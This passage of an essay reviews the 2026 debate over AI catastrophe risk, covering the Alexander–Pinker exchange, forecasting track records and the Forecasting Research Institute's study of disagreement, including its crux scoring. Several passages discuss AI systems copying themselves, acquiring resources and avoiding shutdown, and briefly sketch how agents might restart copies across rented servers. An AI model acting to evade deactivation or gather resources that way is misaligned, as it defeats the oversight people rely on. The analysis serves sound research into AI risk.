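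Alexander answered the point about intelligence with evidence that abilities tend to rise together. In one study he cites, a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists have found a similar factor in rats. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper's argument that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions, although a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. The research findings are good evidence about abilities that researchers have tested, but few benchmarks include work that depends on slow experiments.

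### One-sided arguments and long chains

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), made two charges against the worried side. One was that people hear a lopsided set of arguments, because a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI will be dangerous and nobody has put the same effort into the case against. People who think the idea is nonsense move on to other things and never develop their objections. Members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time opponents.

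Suppose ten people look for arguments that AI is dangerous and one looks for arguments that it isn't, and each finds two plausible ones a year whether or not AI is dangerous. After five years, a newcomer can read 100 arguments for danger and 10 against. The ratio would be the same if AI were safe, so it isn't evidence of danger.

Advocates can also answer each newcomer's objection separately without ever weighing all the objections together. Suppose there are ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being right, and any one of them would defeat the case. Each looks weak alone, but there is an 89% chance that at least one is right.

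The usual reply is that the dominant side in a lopsided debate can still be right. One Samotsvety member pointed out that defenders of evolution also have a large stock of answers to creationists. The charge has also weakened since 2023, because Narayanan, Kapoor, Naam and others have developed detailed sceptical arguments.

Sempere's other charge is that worried observers trust long chains of reasoning built from loose concepts. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted Pinker's harsher complaint about people "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the next few years. He also notes that many early arguments were about imagined designs unlike today's systems.

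Worried observers reply that harm could happen in many ways, so multiplying the probabilities along one chain of steps underestimates the risk. Sempere thinks the truth probably lies closer to the single-chain estimate, but he would give some weight to each view. He also suggests asking whether the concepts are sound enough to support the argument. For example, an argument might give an 80% chance of doom but have a 50% chance of resting on sound concepts. If the estimate would otherwise be 10%, the overall figure is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%.

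Events since 2023 have strengthened part of the chain of reasoning that Sempere distrusted. He listed self-improvement among the worries that might not apply to near-term systems, and METR has since found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research. He also listed a "maximalist desire for world domination", and nothing comparable has appeared. His own estimate of doom was around 10%, which is still a serious risk. He warned that he might be arguing against a worldview from 2016–2019 that nobody still held.

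### A small circle

Some critics think worried observers defer to a few friends and colleagues. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspected social pressure. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people, and thought that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more open to strange ideas, true or false. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile history of the same community, Duncan (2026) argues that the community's past matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

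According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed in May that some of its employees are socially close to people who work for AI developers. One person who wrote its Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated policy would require that person to step aside. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time. Such ties could bias METR's staff towards the alarm their friends feel, but could equally make them reluctant to embarrass their friends' employers.

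The worry also appears to extend well beyond this circle. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was 15–20%. Thousands of researchers can't all belong to one group of friends, although Sempere had already wondered how much the safety community had influenced the views of people in the industry. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that extinction is far from an expert consensus, which is compatible with the survey.

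But the survey didn't cover the next three years. The influence of a small circle is a poor explanation for why people fear AI at all, but it better explains why so many of the most worried people moved their forecasts to 2027 within a few weeks of each other, since they read the same report and often know one another.

### Trends without limits

The forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) accuses effective altruists, whose movement tries to do good using evidence, of extending AI trends too far and pushing back the predicted dates when their forecasts fail. It compares them to Elon Musk, who predicted year after year that Teslas would drive themselves within about a year. During 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for AGI from 2030 to 2033. The post notes that if the date kept slipping by three years every year, by 2033 it would be 2057,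 but concedes in a footnote that this extrapolation is ridiculous.

The post's best evidence is a calculation by Toby Ord. To gain as much from reinforcement learning as from one earlier generation of GPT models, a developer would need about a million times the total training compute of xAI's Grok 4. Even if compute grew fourfold every year, reaching that amount would take about ten years.

Ord's limit applies to one method, and companies had others. OpenAI's figures on perplexity suggest large gains from pretraining in 2026. The post also claimed that AI could do little of financial value for businesses, but a few months later the newsletter Second Thoughts put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion. The critics had good reason to expect one source of progress to run out, but they were wrong to conclude that progress as a whole would stall.

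Worried observers can't take this as proof that no limit is near. Alexander himself accepts that progress will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a compelling argument about where. If nobody knows where the limit is, a forecast should give some weight to the possibility that it comes soon. Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year leaves that possibility out.

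### Guesses with percentages

Big Technology objects that adding a percentage makes a guess about extinction look mathematical. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the dispute. In his November rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) observed that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another.

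These figures are fairly consistent for statements of opinion, though the difference between them would be embarrassing if they were measurements. Under the action threshold in the previous section, they would usually justify the same precautions.

Verbal estimates of probability can be harder to interpret than numerical ones. In a survey that the post about the AI bubble cites, 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. One person who replied to the post took "unlikely" to allow for a chance above 10%, which would be ample reason for concern. Another doubted that respondents used the word so consistently.

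Critics are right to object when someone gives a figure without saying how firmly they hold it. Sempere once met someone who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96% and had done badly on a calibration test. Christiano's "nearer 10% than 1%" is more honest because it shows how rough the estimate is. But a risk can still be large when no one has a reliable number for it.

### Limits that systems keep passing

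Alexander mainly faults Pinker for doubting further progress at each generation of GPT models, beginning with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022, Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 answered the question easily. In 2023, Pinker wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially," noting that current models could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon.

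The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the 2022 discussion, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The blunders were a poor guide to what came next because later models stopped making many of them.

To estimate how much such misses should count, suppose critics who can recognise a limit are right 70% of the time when they announce one, and critics who can't are right 20% of the time. The probability of three wrong announcements in a row is then about 3% for the first kind of critic and 51% for the second. A reader who began with even odds should end up about 95% sure that this critic can't recognise limits. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation treats the three errors as independent, and the same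 belief about intelligence probably lay behind all of them.

In Pinker's defence, doubting *exponential* improvement is a weaker claim than saying that AI has peaked. He has also admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become. If he can't tell where the limit is, his next warning of one should carry little weight by itself, but his inability to tell isn't evidence against a nearby limit.

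### Moving the standard

Worried observers also accuse sceptics of setting a test and dismissing it once a system passes. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson mocks people who confidently say what AI will never do, or who say it "wouldn't matter even if an AI did appear to do it".

A good reply is that some tests are informative only when a system fails. In the discussion that followed the post about the AI bubble, its author gave the example of chess. A computer that can't play chess is clearly not about to match people at everything, but one that can may be no closer, as the three decades since IBM's Deep Blue have shown. Suppose a computer had a 99% chance of playing well if AGI were near and a 90% chance if it weren't. A failure would lower a 10% estimate that AGI is near to about 1.1%, while a success would raise it only to 10.9%.

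Even on this defence, each success has to count for something, and small increases add up. Ten independent successes of that strength would raise the belief from 10% to about 22%. A sceptic who treated every failure as important and is no more worried after dozens of successes has made a mistake, even if each dismissal sounded reasonable.

Worried observers and AI companies shift their standards too. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Six months later he said this was true within Anthropic and some other companies, and then that it was true "on many teams, not uniformly". A commenter at the newsletter Second Thoughts accused it of being equally generous to sceptics, because under its definition the "normal technology" view could win even if AI changed the world far more than any normal technology.

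### Proof that would come too late

Some sceptics ask for evidence that could exist only after a disaster. The post about the AI bubble cites Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and complains that people forecast the end of humanity on evidence too weak for an investment pitch. Mother Jones gives the worried side's answer that if the short timelines are right, there isn't much time to wait for more definitive evidence.

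*Second Thoughts* once said that the explosive view of AI's future and the more cautious view make the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, objected that if that were true, nobody could learn which view was right until then. *Second Thoughts* then softened the claim. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear earlier, but he worries that people won't change their minds because none of it will be a "smoking gun".

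Many sceptics do ask for evidence that researchers could gather in time. The Korea Times wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially to the US government, and Congress to fund tests of high-risk models. The independent oversight Pinker supports would also produce evidence before a catastrophe. So the charge applies only to particular people, and one can check whether it applies to someone by asking what evidence they would accept short of mass deaths.

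The Hugging Face breach was a chance to test whether sceptics dismiss evidence of danger. The Korea Times attributed this year's incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix, and noted that AI-assisted hackers had used faster or more sophisticated versions of old methods. This reading is reasonable, and if it is right, such incidents should become rarer as companies adopt those practices. If they become more frequent or more serious despite better security, people who hold this view should become more worried. A sceptic who would explain away any incident that people survived, whatever its cause, can fairly be accused of dismissing evidence.

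### Attacks on motives

Alexander accused Pinker of making or promoting personal attacks, such as claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied that he admired Alexander's integrity and had never called him names. He still thinks most doom scenarios are preposterous, but he distinguishes attacking an idea from attacking a person.

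Some other attacks were personal. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the prediction but defended Coxon against critics who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but less well placed to judge some other matters.

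Readers can examine an argument without knowing anything about the person who makes it, but that person's honesty and interests matter when they ask readers to believe what they saw inside a company. Sempere defends giving less weight to arguments from people who seem willing to manipulate others, and he has a point on a subject where few readers can check every step.

Worried observers have also attacked their opponents' character. Alexander called Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and looked forward to watching him squirm on stage. The hostility predates this quarrel. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how Aaronson discovered in 2022 that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future dangers "despise each other". Such hostility makes people less willing to admit a mistake to the other side, though it doesn't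 affect the probability of a catastrophe.

### Whether warnings are marketing

Critics often accuse AI companies of spreading fear to make their products seem powerful. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that most industry insiders who warn of extinction want the public to accept AI as inevitable and discuss only how to build it. It says these insiders don't want to stop AI, and that nearly all of them keep working on it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* claims that Silicon Valley has cultivated, and come to believe, a myth of men so brilliant that their inventions endanger everyone. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat insiders as the experts and pay little attention to critics.

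If the warnings are marketing, they have also caused the companies political trouble. Big Technology points out that politicians have used them to call for hearings and pauses, just as OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow quickly and prepare to go public. According to Noahpinion, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and send people who worked on it to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic also told regulators in a filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies often list remote dangers in filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it seems a poor way to attract investors.

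Defector's account also doesn't predict that the heads of the companies would support a slowdown. Amodei called for a coordinated one in September, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. A cynic could answer that leading companies gain from rules that slow their rivals, and that they lose nothing by agreeing to slow down until it happens. That is a plausible explanation for a chief executive, but a poor one for Coxon, who gave up his job, or for the thousands of researchers in the 2024 survey, most of whom had no AI company to promote.

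Big Technology notes that people who speak out can gain personally from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Worried observers likewise charge that interests colour what sceptics believe, since anyone who invests in AI has a reason to think it is safe and that regulation can wait. Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the industry, according to coverage listed by Liron Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Some of the researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024 had industry ties that their article didn't mention.

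Money explains little about Pinker's or Marcus's views, but they have reputations to protect. Pinker has argued against these scenarios for eight years, and it would be awkward for him to decide that he was wrong. Alexander put his name to AI 2027, which has a year in its title. Pinker and Alexander both have a reason to stay consistent, so a reader can give more weight to what each concedes. Pinker's admission that language models surprised him deserves more weight than his insistence that doom is preposterous, and Kokotajlo's postponement of his dates in 2025 deserved more weight than another warning would have.

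### What resolved forecasts show

Nobody can yet score a forecast about extinction, but people on both sides have made shorter-term predictions whose dates have passed. *AI 2027* predicted how fast AI would advance in 2025, and its own forecasters found that the actual pace was about 65% of what they had predicted. They later put the figure closer to 75%.

An event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after its April 2025 start, would arrive in February 2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or in August 2028 at 75%. In November 2026, Pinker noted that 2027 was "about six weeks from now" and had been the forecasters' single most likely year, although he acknowledged that their median dates were later. By the forecasters' own grades, their predictions were too early by only a year or so.

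The individual grades varied widely around the average. The lowest, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the scenario. Second Thoughts first took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo explained that he and his colleagues had since decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed. To use invented numbers, they might have thought that AI made research 15% faster in April and would make it 30% faster by the end of the year, then concluded that the true figures were 0% and 15%. AI's contribution would have grown exactly as fast as they had predicted, but measured from their original starting point, it would show no progress.

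That explanation is reasonable, but it also means they had misjudged how useful AI was at a time when they could observe it. Lifland called the estimate "more of an educated guess" because nobody can measure the speed-up directly. He also described the result as progress being 17% slower than predicted, which would be much closer to the prediction than 17% of the predicted pace. Because the people who produced the figure describe it so differently, it can't support much of an argument for either side.

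Revenue, by contrast, was already ahead of the scenario when the forecasters graded it, according to Lifland, and was further ahead by spring 2026. The companies' valuations had been at 44% of the predicted pace but had roughly caught up by then. Kokotajlo counts the revenue as evidence of real usefulness, since companies pay for what helps them. Second Thoughts called the revenue astonishing for such a young technology, but still low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied.

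Less enthusiastic forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was probably underestimating progress. It had found the same when it scored short-range forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The experts came closer, but both groups had thought it very unlikely.

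AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than most other forecasters expected. This is a reason to take the worried side's forecasts of capability seriously while expecting things to happen somewhat later than predicted.

### Why a record on capability is not a record on danger

Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. One thinks this would lead to catastrophe 4% of the time and the other 40% of the time, so they put the risk of catastrophe by this route at 2% and 20%. If they also agree about every benchmark and revenue figure, they will earn identical scores on every forecast that comes due, and readers can't use those scores to judge which of them is right about the danger, however long the record.

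Forecasting AI progress and forecasting harm also require different knowledge. A person can forecast benchmark scores well by extending trends and checking the results every few months. To forecast harm, they have to judge how more capable systems will behave, whether criminals will use them, and how well companies and governments will respond. They also get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

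The few forecasts about harm that have come due suggest that predicting AI progress accurately doesn't make someone accurate about harm. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared when he wrote his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Pinker expected AI companies to be careful, and now admits he did not foresee how recklessly they would release their products.

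Failed predictions about AI's capabilities still matter when someone's reassurance depends on them. A person who felt safe because they thought AI would never write good code or find flaws in software has lost that reason, and should be more worried unless they have another. Pinker has other reasons to feel safe. GPT-4's ability to count trophies doesn't weaken his argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and his trust in safety engineering depends on how well companies do it.

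## What structured studies of the disagreement found

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI to explain their reasons to each other and to work out what future event would change their minds. By the end, the participants understood each other fairly well, but the two sides' typical estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than 100.

### The tournament of 2022

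From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity over the coming century, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. The specialists included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risks in general. Participants worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the tournament's results and describes the study that followed.

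The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every threat to human survival, but the gap was much wider for AI than for the others, and months of discussion barely changed it.

The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, and both later proved too cautious, so differences in those forecasts could not explain much of the gap. Critics suggested other reasons. Scott Alexander thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said teams commented less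 as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the groups closer.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposed views work together to learn why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The institute's researchers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

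An existential catastrophe meant that humanity went extinct or collapsed for good. Collapse counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below a million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people but left a few million survivors who rebuilt would not count.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI risk. During the project they could question specialists from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, each summarised the other's view and the pair looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

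| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The discussions may explain little of the small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species survived the arrival of humans.

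It isn't unusual for opponents who work together to change their minds so little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. People who disagree about the year 2100 can't run an experiment together, as many of those scholars could, so they can only exchange arguments and wait.

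### Whether the two sides misunderstood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap. The critics' explanation was that the groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. To check it, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

Each group largely understood the other's arguments. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. Concerned participants attributed almost exactly these arguments to them. Sceptics, in turn, correctly reported the fear of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. They also listed one argument that the concerned group seldom gave,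 that people should be cautious about extremely dangerous possibilities even when they are unlikely.

This is good evidence that the sceptics were familiar with the case for danger, but weaker evidence that there were no misunderstandings. Someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misread them. The report calls the evidence "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion, but "moderate" is more accurate because the study had only 22 people and no comparison group.

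### How the researchers scored a crux

A second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, there should be a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger matter. Participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They also examined four questions more closely, spending about an hour on each.

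For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would consider catastrophe after a "yes". The researchers used the conservation of expected evidence to calculate how likely each person would have to consider catastrophe after a "no".

They then gave each question two scores. "Value of information" measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It begins with the uncertainty in a forecast *p*:

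H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. If a "yes" has probability *c* and would change the forecast to *p*₁, while a "no" would change it to *p*₀, the published scores fit the formula

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

A question's value is the uncertainty a person has now minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.217 today and will be 0.213 on average once she knows the answer. The question therefore removes about 2% of her uncertainty, while knowing whether the catastrophe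 would happen would remove all of it.

A question scores zero if neither answer would change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant it calls Eve, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack killing or injuring at least 100 people before 2030, but her forecast would stay at 3% whether or not one happened.

These percentages make a crux look weaker than many readers would expect, but "2% of the maximum" doesn't mean that the answer would hardly matter to Alice. The answer to her question would move her forecast by 5.6 percentage points on average, while the oracle would move it by 32. On that simpler measure, her question is worth about 17% of an oracle, not 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably chose a logarithmic score because many sceptics had very low forecasts, and they thought a change from 0.1% to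 0.2% was often more important than one from 15% to 18%.

"Value of discrimination" measures how much the answer to a question should reduce disagreement between two people. The researchers estimate how far apart the two would be after a "yes" and after a "no", then weight these distances by a compromise between the two people's probabilities for each answer. To find the compromise, they multiply the two people's odds and take the square root. A negative score means the two should disagree more once they know the answer.

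### A crux worked through

The question most often expected to reduce disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

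The researchers worked it through for the pair with the median score, to whom they gave the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Blake's odds of a "yes" are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.46, so the compromise odds are 0.285, a probability of 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, because they apply the 5.35% reduction from their logarithmic measure to the original gap. Either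 way, the best question in the study should narrow the gap by about one point on average.

Even that point depends on the compromise. Yael expects no narrowing by her own probabilities, because her rise after a "yes" exactly balances her fall after a "no". Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than she does, so he expects her to come down by nearly two points.

The evidence of 2026 makes a "yes" more likely than it seemed in 2023, but doesn't settle the question. The Hugging Face breach is relevant, but it doesn't show that the agents could support themselves with money and computing power or survive a determined effort to switch them off. The question is also vague about how hard they must be to switch off. A system that rents servers from several companies and restarts a copy whenever one goes down would be much easier to build than one that takes over secure computing centres. Four years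 remain, and the median sceptic's original estimate of 1% now looks too low.

Suppose Blake and Yael both raised the probability of a "yes" to 60%. By their stated forecasts, Blake should then put the chance of catastrophe at 0.21% and Yael at 26.1%, widening the gap to nearly 26 percentage points. The researchers expected this question to bring people's views closer together mainly because they expected the answer to be "no", which would make the worried people less worried.

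The gap would narrow much more as a ratio than in percentage points. After a "yes", the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, and the median concerned participant would be at 25%. They would still be 24 points apart, but the ratio between their estimates would have fallen from 250 to 25. A tenfold rise could also bring a sceptic's estimate high enough to make a precaution worth taking. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

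A "yes" would not make everyone in the concerned group more worried. Some said it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time, or that it would prompt governments to act.

### Why events before 2030 explained so little

Most questions did worse than the one about METR. The table gives the median answers to some of them. The medians in one row can come from different people, so they aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

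| By 2030, will… | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptics | Concerned forecast after yes / no | Sceptical forecast after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group find the three abilities? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
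| AI solve novel mathematical problems? | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Progress in AI's abilities alone would have moved the sceptics very little. Their median forecast was the same whether or not AI became a competent programmer, and barely changed if it solved new problems in mathematics. A sceptic from this group who has watched the progress of 2026 without becoming more alarmed may simply be reacting as they said they would. The sceptics had asked for other evidence, such as a system that seized resources or caused deaths. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would go to 1.3%, but the median sceptic put the chance of two such disasters at only about 0.25%.

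Some answers would push the groups apart. One question was whether three of the five alignment researchers, a group that included Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. A "yes" would greatly reassure the concerned group but wouldn't move most sceptics, who had not trusted those researchers' reasoning to begin with. Both groups thought a "yes" unlikely, so the probable result was a "no" and a wider gap. Christiano's warnings in November 2026 make a "no" even more likely.

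Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events due by 2030 leave most of the disagreement unexplained, and that any single question accounts for about 5–10% of it. This is the study's most important result for someone judging near-term danger, because it suggests that two well-informed people could agree about everything that happens in the next few years and still disagree widely about the danger.

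The study has two limits. The researchers tested questions only one at a time, not how participants would respond if several surprising things happened together, and a combination might explain much more of the disagreement than any single question. Also, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has to regard most alarming events as very unlikely, so the small scores partly reflect how confident the sceptics were.

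The result is also weaker for people who now expect decisive events before 2030. The concerned participants' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, whereas Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. A hypothetical observer might see a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030, and put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, which gives an overall figure of 20%, the same as the concerned group's. A sceptic might give the explosion a 2% chance and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% in either case. With a compromise probability of 12.5% for the explosion, learning whether it happened would shrink the expected gap between their forecasts from about 20 points to 12. That fall of nearly 40% is several times what the best question in the study achieved.

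That works only if the observer actually lowers their estimate to 10% when 2030 passes without the predicted event. Someone who moved the date to 2034 and kept the same overall estimate would break the rule that made the 2030 forecast informative.

People may also disagree about what an early intelligence explosion would mean. The researchers asked participants how their level of worry would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which most people would take as a sign of extremely capable AI. Both groups were divided. Overall, ten participants said it would make them more worried, eight said less and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control powerful systems, while others thought it would show that the systems had become dangerous.

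80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that some of the most important questions will stay highly uncertain, and that people will have to decide how to live and act anyway. That seems right for the chance of catastrophe by 2100, but less clearly so for the next three years, because the most worried observers have now made forecasts that could prove wrong within that time.

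### Agreement over a thousand years

The researchers found much more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI (through misuse, by accident or on purpose), the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

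| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because the median answers to separate questions need not add up. The answers still clearly show that both groups thought it quite possible that AI would eventually do terrible harm, and that the concerned group expected most of the danger this century.

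Part of the agreement comes from the broader definition. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates disagreements about definitions from those about facts, causes and morals, a distinction that applies here. The two groups' forecasts for existential catastrophe before 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, but their forecasts for the wider set of harms differed by a factor of less than 5. Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill the last few million people, which matters a great deal to a question about extinction but very little to someone who wants to avoid losing half of humanity. That doubt doesn't explain the whole gap, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%.

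The agreement about the next thousand years is little help in judging near-term danger, because a sceptic can expect serious harm in the 24th century and still see no reason to do anything unusual before 2029.

### From human-level AI to far greater capability

Ajeya Cotra thinks the dispute is largely about how long it will take to get from AI that matches people to AI that far surpasses them, which fits much of what these studies found. People can adapt if it takes decades, as they have to other technologies, but if it takes months they will have almost no time to notice a problem and correct it.

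The study strongly supports her. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

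The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might include the most important ones, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software. AI might run short of suitable data, since it can learn only so much from text. People might also decide against using it widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment at 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up its own improvement, and that it could act through people and computer networks without robots.

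This makes the research on AI speeding up its own development more relevant than most of the questions participants tested. Davidson's distinction between automating AI research and setting off a runaway matches Cotra's diagnosis, and Erdil's doubts about fixed computing power concern the runaway. Good evidence about how fast progress would continue after automation might therefore change the minds of people who would not be persuaded by another benchmark score.

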